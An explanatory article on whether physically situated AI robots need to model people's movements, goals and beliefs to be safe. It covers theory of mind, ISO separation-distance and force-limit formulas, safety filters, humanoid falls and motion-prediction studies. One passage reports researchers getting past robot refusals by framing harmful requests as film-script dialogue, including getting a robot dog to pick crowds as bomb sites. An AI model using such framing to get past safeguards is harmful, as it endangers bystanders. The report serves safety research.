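# Do robots need to understand people to be safe? Embodied cognition and social understanding in physically situated AI agents

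## The question and the ideas behind it

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a household robot or a self-driving car. For decades, engineers kept factory robots safe mainly by keeping people away from them. A programmer fixed the arm's path in advance, and a cage or laser tripwire closed off the space it moved through. Newer robots run on general-purpose AI models, plan their own actions from a spoken request, and work in rooms with people. Researchers disagree about how much these robots need to understand about people to avoid hurting them.

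Physically situated AI agents rely mainly on two types of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. On a robot, it is often the planner. Given a camera picture and the request "make tea", it returns steps such as "fill the kettle", which other software turns into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes directly from images and an instruction to movement. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks and policy, explains that a VLA treats control as next-token prediction, so it generates movement commands piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words. The difference matters for safety because another program can check a written plan before the robot moves, and a VLA need not write one.

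Researchers use "embodied" in different ways. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research programme from Meta, applies the term to on-screen avatars and smart glasses as well as robots. An avatar cannot directly injure anyone, so the question of physical safety arises mostly for the robots.

### Where such robots are in use

Most robots at work in late 2026 are of an older type. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the number of industrial robots in use at 5 million in 2025. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly mass-market household machines. The federation drew these sales figures from a sample of 238 suppliers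 and did not scale them up to the whole industry.

Humanoid robots are harder to count. The federation's figure for 2025 is about 7,000 full-size machines. According to a Reuters report relayed in CursDeGuvernare's *Aproape 7.000 roboți umanoizi, vânduți în 2025* (2026), this excludes consumer and military units, and many of the 7,000 went to research institutes or to companies that use them to collect training data. For the first half of 2026 alone, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three totals: 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. These organizations probably do not all define "humanoid" the same way.

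None of these totals shows how many robots work unsupervised next to untrained people. Among humanoids the number is probably small. The International Federation of Robotics describes most current uses as specialised and often dependent on a remote human operator, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes the humanoids meant for tidying homes as prototypes. The main exception is self-driving taxis, which already operate among the public in big cities. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted in the same paper, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. There can be little accident data yet on general-purpose robots in homes. The closest evidence is from workplaces. Perlo and colleagues note that several reports document a rise in industrial injuries after firms introduced AI-controlled robots.

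### A kitchen, and four kinds of harm

Suppose an adult is frying onions at the stove, a small child is playing on the floor, and a wheeled robot with one arm is asked to make tea. The robot has to cross the room, fill and boil the kettle, carry it to a mug, pour, and put the mug down somewhere. Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety at Oxford, points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory of the pour are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A developer can forbid a chatbot to give out a bomb recipe, no matter who asks, but nobody can forbid pouring in the same way, because whether a pour is dangerous depends on what else is in the room.

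To avoid scalding the child's hand in the example, the robot only has to detect a hand under the spout and stop. A camera and a simple rule could do that without any information about what the child wants or thinks. Other accidents in the same kitchen are harder to prevent this way, so it helps to separate four kinds of harm.

The most familiar danger is harmful contact, in which the robot, or something it is holding or pouring, hits, pins or burns a person. For example, its arm might swing into a person stepping back from a stove, or it might pour hot water on someone's hand.

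An ordinary task can also cause harm in the wrong circumstances. The robot makes the tea correctly, sets the mug on a low table and rolls away, and a minute later the child pulls the mug over. This is a contextual hazard, because the robot touched nobody and the danger came from combining a normal request with this particular room. Perlo and colleagues give a similar case, in which a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not infer that the glass will probably fall and break.

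A person can also be hurt by their own mistaken or startled reaction. For example, the robot might move a hot pan to make room for the kettle while the adult's back is turned. She then reaches for the handle where it used to be and burns her fingers on the metal. Or the robot's arm might appear suddenly at the edge of her vision, making her jerk away and spill the oil. In both cases, the robot may have kept a reasonable distance from her.

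The last kind is harm to privacy, dignity or autonomy. A robot that makes tea in someone's kitchen every day carries cameras and microphones through their home. It could record a quarrel, infer an illness, or refuse to hand an adult a knife because it has classed her as unsteady. Perlo and colleagues warn that mobile robots can monitor behaviour, infer preferences and feed what they collect into later training without the informed consent of the people they observe. Better understanding of people might reduce the other three kinds of harm, but it may be the cause of this one.

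### A ladder of human models

A human model is any part of a system that predicts or explains what a person will do, want, believe or feel. The term covers a line of code that predicts the child will keep crawling in the same direction at the same speed. It also covers whatever a VLA has learned about people from its training data, although nobody wrote this down and only testing can show what it has learned. The table arranges human models by what they predict.

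| Rung | What the model predicts | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Where a person's body will be over the next few seconds | The adult is about to step back into the path of the arm |
| Goal | What the person is trying to achieve | The child is making for the biscuits beside the kettle |
| Belief | What the person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | The adult thinks the pan is where she left it |
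| Reaction | How the person will respond to what the robot does | The adult will flinch if the arm comes from behind her |
| Social context | What the people present, their roles and relationships, the setting and its norms call for | The child asks for tea too, and nobody should hand her a hot mug |

The ladder runs roughly from claims about a person's body to claims about their mind and then their place among other people. A rung does not necessarily require the ones below it. For example, a robot could follow a rule about children and hot drinks without being able to predict where a child will crawl. Physical safeguards sit below the whole ladder. They limit distance, speed, force or motion whatever the AI model outputs.

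Different levels of understanding can sometimes prevent the same harm. The robot might avoid startling the adult by predicting her reactions, or by always approaching slowly from the front, which requires no prediction about her. So for each level, we have to ask which harm the added understanding prevents and whether something simpler would prevent it just as well.

### Theory of mind

The goal and belief rungs correspond to what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by ascribing goals, beliefs and other mental states. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because ascribing them lets one predict what others will do.

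The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videos of a human actor trying to get at bananas that were out of reach, for instance because they hung from the ceiling or a box stood in the way. The trainer froze the tape near the end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

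Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this result could not settle what Sarah was doing. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. She might have thought that the actor wanted the banana and knew how to get it, which was the reading they favoured. Or she might have put herself in his place and chosen what she would have done, which they called "empathy". They suggested that empathy could be ruled out if Sarah's choices changed depending on who the actor was. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998) judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that this line of work had made no substantial progress.

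The alternatives apply fairly well to machines. A robot may correctly predict what the adult will do next by matching the scene to thousands of similar ones, and it may fail when the scene is new. The empathy reading has a different weakness, because it includes the other person's purpose but not what that person knows. A robot that used its own information to work out what it would do in the child's place would predict that the child will leave the kettle alone, because its sensors register that the kettle is hot, which the child may not know.

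Philosophers and psychologists have since developed three main accounts of how people understand one another, which Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, an encyclopedia entry, set side by side:

- On the inference account, people work out what others think and want from their behaviour, using general knowledge of how minds work.
- On the simulation account, people use their own minds as the model: they imagine being in the other's situation and see what they would think or do. Premack and Woodruff's "empathy" is close to this.
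- On the interaction account, people come to understand each other mostly by dealing with each other, through shared attention and joint action, without first working out a hidden mental state.

Defenders of the interaction account accept that adults can reason about beliefs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, they regard this as a specialised skill that people rarely use in everyday dealings. Each account suggests a different kind of robot. If people understand each other by inference, a VLM that reasons well about people in text has much of what it needs. If they do so by simulation, a robot might run its own planning software from the child's position and with the child's information. On the interaction account, a robot could correctly answer every written question about the adult's beliefs and still be clumsy, even dangerous, when it and the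 adult reach for the same pan.

### Embodied cognition

Embodied cognition is a family of theories about how thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings. The weak claim is that the body influences thought, and the strong claim is that bodily activity is part of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is an ingredient. Everyone agrees that the body at least influences thought, as the oven influences the scone. Defenders of the strong claim hold that the body is also an ingredient of thought, like the baking powder. Critics, including the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that something can be closely causally connected to thinking without being part of it.

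The labels "weak" and "strong" do not have fixed meanings. Newen and Gallagher use "weak" for the view that thinking partly consists of brain activity typical of sensing and moving. For example, brain areas that control the foot become active when people hear the verb "kick". They use "strong" for views that features outside the brain, such as posture or the state of the gut, also form part of a thought. For robots, whether the body only influences thought or forms part of it has more obvious consequences than this distinction does. If the body only influences how humans come to understand each other, engineers might supply that influence by other means, such as large amounts of recorded human movement. If bodily activity is part of that understanding, a model that has only processed images and text lacks something that more images and text will not provide.

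Even the strong claim does not settle the safety question, because it concerns what human understanding consists of. A robot's predictions could be good enough to keep a kettle away from a child without amounting to human understanding. It is also unclear whether every kind of body would help. Some theorists of embodied cognition hold that creatures with different bodies form different concepts of their surroundings, and a wheeled machine with a gripper and no skin is physically very different from a toddler. The evidence for this family of theories is also uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes doubts about whether some of the field's most-cited findings replicate, though it adds that much of psychology has the same problem.

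### What "need" could mean

The claim that robots need to understand people to be safe can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

The strongest version of the claim, that no robot can be safe without a model of people, is hard to defend. A robot that stays switched off won't scald anyone, and a slow one that freezes whenever someone comes within two metres will seldom hurt anyone. But neither would be much use for making tea in a busy kitchen. Roboticists call the freezing robot's fault over-conservatism, which means refusing, restricting or halting an action that was safe to carry out.

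A more interesting reading is that a robot needs to understand people, in the sense of modelling them, to do its job among them without harming them. Whether that is true depends on the task, the type of harm and how well simpler safeguards work. A limit on speed and force greatly reduces harmful contact, but it cannot prevent harm from the mug on the low table once the robot has left the room, so the case for some understanding looks stronger there.

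The mildest reading is that understanding people helps a robot cause fewer injuries, or serve more tea at the same level of risk, though other measures could achieve as much. Reliability matters a lot because any protection that relies on a robot's model of people fails whenever the model is wrong. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day.

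Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Fung and colleagues hold that agents need a model of the user's mind as well as of the physical world, though their argument is mostly about working well with people and much less about injuring them. Someone who accepts the interaction account would look for safety in how robot and person adjust to each other from moment to moment, and would expect less from a better model of hidden beliefs. A defender of the strong claim about embodiment would doubt that a system without a suitable body can understand people at all. Anyone who takes the privacy risks seriously has a reason to want robots that model people as little as the job allows.

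Barez's and Fung's positions are closer than they look. A zone around a person moves when the person moves, so even a robot that relies on such zones has to find and track the people in the room, including the child. Whether it needs to know anything more about her depends on how well it can protect her by knowing only where she is.

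## Safeguards that do not model the person's mind

A robot can do a lot to protect the adult and child in the kitchen while treating them only as moving bodies. It can stay far enough away to stop in time, or move so gently that a collision causes no injury. A separate program can block dangerous commands before they reach the motors. Engineers developed these methods mainly for factories.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

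In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between a person and the robot, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance falls below a minimum called the protective separation distance. Engineers calculate this minimum by assuming that the person starts walking straight towards the robot at the worst possible moment. The minimum allows for how far both of them move while the robot takes a fraction of a second to register this and a little longer to brake.

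*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the sum term by term, following ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2016), the International Organization for Standardization, issued this specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. With simplified symbols, and assuming that the robot brakes at a constant rate, the distance is:

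S = v(r + b) + wr + wb/2 + m

Here *v* is the person's speed, *w* is the robot's speed, *r* is the robot's reaction time and *b* is its braking time. The person walks *v*(*r* + *b*) before the robot stops. The robot travels *wr* before its brakes act and *wb*/2 while braking, because its average speed during braking is half its starting speed. The margin *m* covers how far a hand can reach past the sensors before they detect it, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

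If the adult walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving at 1.0 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, she covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before it stops. The arm covers 0.10 m before it starts braking and 0.15 m while it brakes. The protective distance is therefore 0.89 m plus margins. The margins from *Distributed Virtual Model Control* total 0.12 m, which brings the distance to 1.01 m.

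ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots, which includes a binding annex on the separation distance.

A robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner watches two zones. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed it, and stops when the person enters the inner zone. If the boundaries were 1 m and 2 m from the robot, it would run at half speed when a person stood 1.5 m away.

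These safeguards ensure only that the robot has stopped moving by the time someone reaches it. The adult can still walk into the stationary arm, and the child can grab the hot kettle in its gripper.

### Limiting the force of a collision

A robot that hands somebody a mug cannot stay a metre away. For such tasks engineers use power and force limiting, which permits contact but caps how hard it can be. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. Engineers treat the part of the body that the robot might hit as a spring with stiffness *k*. The energy it can absorb before the force reaches the limit *F* is:

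E = F²/(2k)

The robot then has to move slowly enough that a collision transfers no more energy than this. If μ is the product of the two colliding masses divided by their sum, the highest permitted speed is:

u = F/√(μk)

For example, with a force limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and a μ of 2 kg, the energy limit is 0.1 joules and the speed limit is about 0.32 m/s. A heavier arm would have to move more slowly, as would one that might hit a stiffer part of the body, such as the forehead.

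The pressure thresholds in ISO/TS 15066 come largely from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on each of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The thresholds therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. Nobody measured them on small children. ISO expected the specification's force and power values to change in later editions. In the 2025 standard, the annex on distance is binding, but the annex on contact limits is guidance.

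Force limits also do little to address hazards from what the robot is carrying. If a robot holding a kettle bumps the child at 0.3 m/s, the impact might not bruise her, but it could spill boiling water on her. This is one reason ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 text. ISO holds that only a whole application, including the objects the robot handles, can qualify as collaborative.

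### Overriding unsafe commands

An AI model may still output a movement that breaks these limits. A safety filter checks each command just before it reaches the motors and changes it if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that the filter computes from the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. Engineers define *h* to be zero or more whenever the situation is safe. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), *h* is the smallest distance predicted between the robot and the person if the robot braked now, minus a required minimum of 0.25 m.

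The filter lets through only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin *h* changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. If γ is 2 per second, the margin may shrink at no more than 1 m/s when half a metre is left, and at no more than 0.2 m/s when 0.1 m is left. At zero, it may not shrink at all. If the robot starts out safe and can always find a command that meets the condition, it stays safe. A filter typically picks the permitted command closest to the original, so the robot might still carry the kettle to the counter, but more slowly or on a wider path around the adult.

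The robot cannot always find such a command. In a test with a real arm and a live person, Parma and colleagues recorded moments when the margin was negative and the arm was still moving towards the person. The person had approached faster than the filter estimated, and the arm could not reverse instantly. It braked and then backed away. The researchers suggest a larger minimum distance. The safety guarantee, which their paper describes as mathematical, holds only while people move roughly as the filter predicts and the motors can respond in time.

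### What cautious assumptions cost

A fixed walking speed is already a simple model of human behavior, covering how fast a person might approach but not whether they will. The required distance depends heavily on the speed chosen. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small, which would cut the distance in the worked example from 0.89 m to 0.57 m before margins. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, gives 2.0 m/s as one of the approach speeds in ISO 13855, the standard on how far to place safeguards from a hazard, which would raise the distance to 1.05 m. A child running at 3 m/s would need 1.45 m, so even the usual "worst case" does not cover some things that people do.

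For an adult who is standing at the stove, on the other hand, 1.6 m/s is far too cautious. Engineers can turn the distance formula around to find the highest speed *w* that the robot may have when the person is at distance *d*:

w = √(v² + (ar)² + 2a(d − m)) − ar − v

Here *a* is the robot's braking deceleration. With the settings Parma and colleagues used (a human speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m), the robot may move at up to 1 m/s when the person is 1.48 m away. At 1 m the limit is 0.56 m/s, and at 0.49 m it must stand still. The robot would rarely reach full speed in a small kitchen.

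Parma and colleagues measured the downside of this in a simulation where a robot arm moved objects around a fixed circuit for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, near a virtual person whose movements came from recordings. They compared a standard controller, which applied the speed limit above, with two filters that accounted for the person's measured acceleration.

| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
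|---|---|---|
| Standard limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Filter that may leave the path freely | 994 | 62.91% |
| Filter that slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The standard controller took about six minutes per lap, against 19 seconds for the filter that stayed near the path. The filter that completed the most laps missed more than a third of the points it was supposed to reach and swung into the person's workspace. Better prediction probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because both filters could also steer the arm around the person, while the standard controller had to slow down or wait until the path was clear. Still, the comparison shows how much less work a robot can do when it is programmed to assume that people will always walk straight at it, and why engineers want to predict movement more accurately, including with models that learn from data.

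### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When an ordinary robot arm malfunctions, cutting the power usually makes it safe because mechanical brakes hold it in place. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told the Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

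The distance formula treats a stationary robot as harmless, but a humanoid 1.8 m tall can stop walking and then fall onto someone standing more than a metre away. A humanoid may also need longer to stop without losing its balance. If the robot in the worked example took one second to brake, the protective distance would rise from 0.89 m to 2.36 m before margins.

The third generation of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop as its dedicated safety function, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility later added a category 1 stop, which, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a halt without falling over.

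Agility Robotics unveiled its humanoid robot Digit 5 in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models had to work behind barriers and that Agility designed Digit 5 to work without them. The robot weighs 129 kg, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, so a fall could be serious. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes how the robot moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance. If the person comes very close, it can fold its legs and sit down. Once seated, it would fall a much shorter distance, and it can also switch off its motors.

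The robot's movement is a programmed response to detecting a person nearby, although Tangermann (2026) likened it to cowering in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it involves predicting what the person wants or believes. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. For now, most of the evidence that the system works comes from the company. Claims Journal still rates legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

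Other manufacturers deal with falls differently. Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that its humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. To prevent tipping, Dexmate puts its robots on wheels and keeps the battery and electronics low in the base. Wheels look like the safer choice for making tea on a flat kitchen floor.

### Standards for factories and homes

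ISO has not yet published a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings. Agility proposed a new standard to fill this gap, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. ISO is now reviewing a committee draft, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The Wall Street Journal reports that ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

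Even then, it will not cover the kitchen, because the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 10218-2 also excludes household products, does not cover the mobility hazards of a robot arm on a mobile platform, and assumes that the people nearby are working adults. The tea-making robot falls outside it on all of these grounds. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robots themselves, spells out such exclusions in much more detail than the 2011 edition.

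For mobile robots outside industry, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, including mobile servants. Home-robot makers can also borrow factory safety methods, whose principles ISO said in 2016 could be useful elsewhere, but they would have to recheck the numbers for children and frail people. It is unclear whether researchers are paying enough attention to this. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, but that research was slow to adopt key safety standards.

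### Should safety depend on the AI model?

Barez argues for safety layers that do not rely on the AI model, based partly on experiments in which he and colleagues in the United States tried to trick AI-controlled robots. The robots rejected openly malicious commands such as "hit that person", but their safeguards failed when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, the team got a commercial robot dog to identify crowds as good places for a bomb. A limit on how fast a robot arm may move near someone's face works the same way regardless of what the user tells the AI model.

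A second layer also catches honest mistakes. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 100 mistakes a day. If every mistake were dangerous and the second layer missed one in a thousand, one would get through about every ten days. But this holds only if the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. If both depend on the same camera and steam from the kettle hides the child, they are likely to fail together.

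It is difficult to make a robot's safety system completely independent of AI. Digit 5, for example, uses AI algorithms to detect people, so its safety system depends on those algorithms being right, even if the software that plans its work does not influence when it stops. Detecting people is easier to test than planning, because whether somebody is within two metres has a definite answer, while whether a plan is sensible often depends on the circumstances.

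Some developers want the safety system and the planner to work more closely together. Amit Goel of the chip company Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often and with much more context. Nvidia's system is meant to stop the robot in unsafe conditions and let it continue in safe ones. Sharing more information could reduce unnecessary stops, but the more the safety system relies on the planner's information, the less able it is to catch the planner's errors.

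Barez also co-wrote a paper in *Science Robotics* that relies more on the AI model itself for safety. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the paper's recommendations, which include written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training on data about safe and unsafe actions. George Pappas, the senior author, argues that robots need the judgement to recognise hazards that depend on context. His view is compatible with Barez's call for independent safeguards if those safeguards set a minimum level of protection and the model's judgement adds to it.

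His own bomb example shows why the minimum would not be enough. A robot dog could carry a package to a crowd, stop a metre away, put it down gently and leave without breaking any limit on distance, speed or force.

### The four harms in the kitchen

These safeguards work best against harmful contact, and engineers can extend the protected zone to include the kettle's spout. They protect less well if the child runs in faster than the engineers assumed, or if the danger comes from heat and spilled water.

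These safeguards do almost nothing about contextual hazards such as the mug on the low table, which require a judgement, or at least a rule, about where a hot drink is safe with a child around.

These safeguards offer partial protection against mistaken or startled reactions. Slow movement probably helps, and Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people when it is about to move. But no limit on distance or force protects the adult from the hot pan that the robot moved behind her back. A safeguard might also cause such a reaction, for example if a 129 kg machine suddenly dropped into a squat next to someone carrying hot oil.

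Safeguards that collect little information about people are better for privacy. A laser scanner, for example, can measure how far away someone is without identifying them. But even simple safeguards can lead to more data collection. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes installing a camera box in the factory cell, tracking where people stand over time and using the resulting heatmaps to redesign the protective zones. This might save space and working time in a factory, but in a home the same heatmaps would record where the family spends its day.

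## Predicting where people will go and what they want

A robot that could predict where people will go would not have to assume that anyone nearby might walk straight at it, and it could get out of someone's way before she came close. Roboticists mainly predict a person's movements either by extending the path she is already on or by working out what she is trying to reach and assuming she will take a sensible route there.

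### Extending a person's path

The simplest predictor is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that a person will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. It takes the step between her last two recorded positions and repeats it. If the adult in the kitchen has just moved 0.4 m to the left in 0.4 seconds, the model places her 1 m further left after one second and 2 m further left after two.

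A constant-velocity model, which assumes that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, can predict where they will go more accurately than neural networks, even though the networks can also use a person's earlier movements and those of people nearby. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on video recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's walk and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers trained the networks on four of the places and tested them on the fifth. On average, the constant-velocity model's final position was off by 0.83 m, compared with 0.91 m and 0.94 m for two leading networks and 2.08 m for a basic recurrent network, which reads positions one at a time.

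The networks had partly learned the layout of the places in their training data. In the Hotel scene, most people walked at right angles to the main direction of travel in the other four scenes. A simple network's final error there was 3.12 m, compared with 0.51 m for a constant-velocity model. Schöller and colleagues also found that the networks made almost no use of a person's earlier movements, and that data about neighbouring pedestrians made their predictions worse.

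Some networks output several possible paths, and researchers often score them only on the closest one. When Schöller and colleagues gave constant velocity the same advantage, by generating 20 paths with random changes of direction, its average error along the path fell from 0.39 m to 0.28 m. That was slightly better than the 0.32 m of Social GAN, a well-known network of this type, although Social GAN did better in three of the five places. The error fell only because the method had 20 tries. A robot in a kitchen cannot know in advance which of 20 guesses is right, so this scoring exaggerates how useful the predictions are.

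A constant-velocity model would probably predict movement less accurately in a kitchen than on a street. Pedestrians mostly walk in straight lines, while a cook turns every few steps, and the model handles sudden turns worst.

How much this matters depends on how long the robot takes to stop. The robot arm in the earlier example needed 0.4 seconds, and few people can get far from a straight path in that time. Over 4.8 seconds, the average error of 0.83 m is almost as large as the arm's protective distance of 0.89 m. Predictions that far ahead can help a robot choose a convenient route, but they are too inaccurate to replace the protective distance. Parma and colleagues' safety filters used a person's measured acceleration, which makes sense over the short time a robot takes to brake. But over 4.8 seconds, assuming constant acceleration gave the largest errors in Schöller's comparison, because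 people who are speeding up soon stop accelerating.

### Does better prediction make a robot safer?

A more accurate predictor does not necessarily make a robot safer. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested this in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, using an experimental Honda robot that balances on a ball. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 m lab space while people walked through it. In the "cooperative" trials, three people walked normally. In the "aggressive" trials, one person walked straight ahead and left it to the robot to avoid a collision. In the "distracted" trials, one person crossed the space and quickly turned back.

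Ten times a second, the robot's planning software compared ten directions of travel and chose the best one given people's predicted positions. The researchers changed only the predictor, which was either constant velocity or Social GAN with 1 or 20 possible futures. The table gives the average prediction error in metres.

| Walkers | Constant velocity | Social GAN, 1 future | Social GAN, 20 futures |
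|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.257 |
| Aggressive | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.276 |
| Distracted | 0.462 | 0.504 | 0.345 |

Social GAN had the lowest error in every condition when it predicted 20 possible futures, although part of this advantage probably comes from scoring only the best of the 20. But Poddar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between predictors in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to cross the space. They had found the same in a simulation where constant velocity was the more accurate predictor.

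Prediction may still help despite this result. The study had 20 trials per predictor in the cooperative condition and only 10 in each of the others, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN. Even the best predictor was often wrong by nearly a metre, a large error in such a small space, so a much more accurate one might have made a difference.

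Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, found clearer benefits. Their participants did a shared task at close range with a standard robot and with one that adapted its movements to the person. With the adaptive robot, people finished 5.57% faster, and the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. The person and robot moved at the same time 19.9% more, and the robot spent 17.3% less time idle and the person 2.96% less. Participants also felt safer and more comfortable.

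A greater distance gives the robot more room to stop, so it can work faster. Under Parma and colleagues' speed limit, increasing a distance of 1 m by 15.1% would raise the permitted speed from 0.56 m/s to 0.71 m/s. A greater distance is not, however, direct evidence of fewer injuries.

The two experiments are compatible because Lasota and Shah compared a robot that adapted to the person with one that did not, while both of Poddar's predictors allowed the robot to adapt. Taking some account of where a person is moving may bring most of the benefit, and more precise forecasts may add much less. This conclusion is tentative because the tasks and robots were very different.

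Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* that a robot that keeps changing its path to adapt to a worker is hard to predict, which can make the worker anxious. They combined this kind of planning with devices that signal through touch where the robot is about to move.

*Winding Through* (2021) points out that constant-velocity prediction cannot represent cooperation in crowds, such as two people each moving aside to let the other pass. A robot that expects nobody to make room may find every route blocked and freeze. Roboticists still use the method, and *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to pedestrians walking in straight lines. Other researchers are looking for cues that come before a change of direction. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human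 collision-avoidance direction*, for example, examines whether the turn of a person's waist shows which way they will step to avoid a robot.

### Inferring a goal from someone's steps

Knowing where people usually go helps with predictions over longer periods. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a system that groups recorded walks into typical routes and uses the start of a new walk to predict where it will end. On average, the system's predictions included the correct destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a constant-velocity prediction. The system has an advantage in this comparison because it can list several destinations.

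In the kitchen, goals matter most for the child, but a robot can protect her without inferring them. Suppose she is crawling along the counter towards the biscuits beside the kettle. A constant-velocity model predicts that she will crawl straight past, whereas a robot that infers that she wants the biscuits could move the kettle while she is still 2 m away. A rule never to leave a hot kettle within a child's reach would protect her just as well. Goal inference is more useful when no such rule is available, for instance when the robot needs to pass behind the adult, who might turn either to the stove or to the fridge.

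Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a mathematical account of how people infer goals. Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goal would make them a sensible choice. It combines two pieces of information using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

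The term on the left is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what she has done. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with. To find the probability of an action, the model assumes that people usually choose efficient actions but sometimes don't:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

Here *Q* is how much the action helps with the goal, and β is how strongly the person favours helpful actions. She acts at random if β is zero and almost always takes the best action if β is very large.

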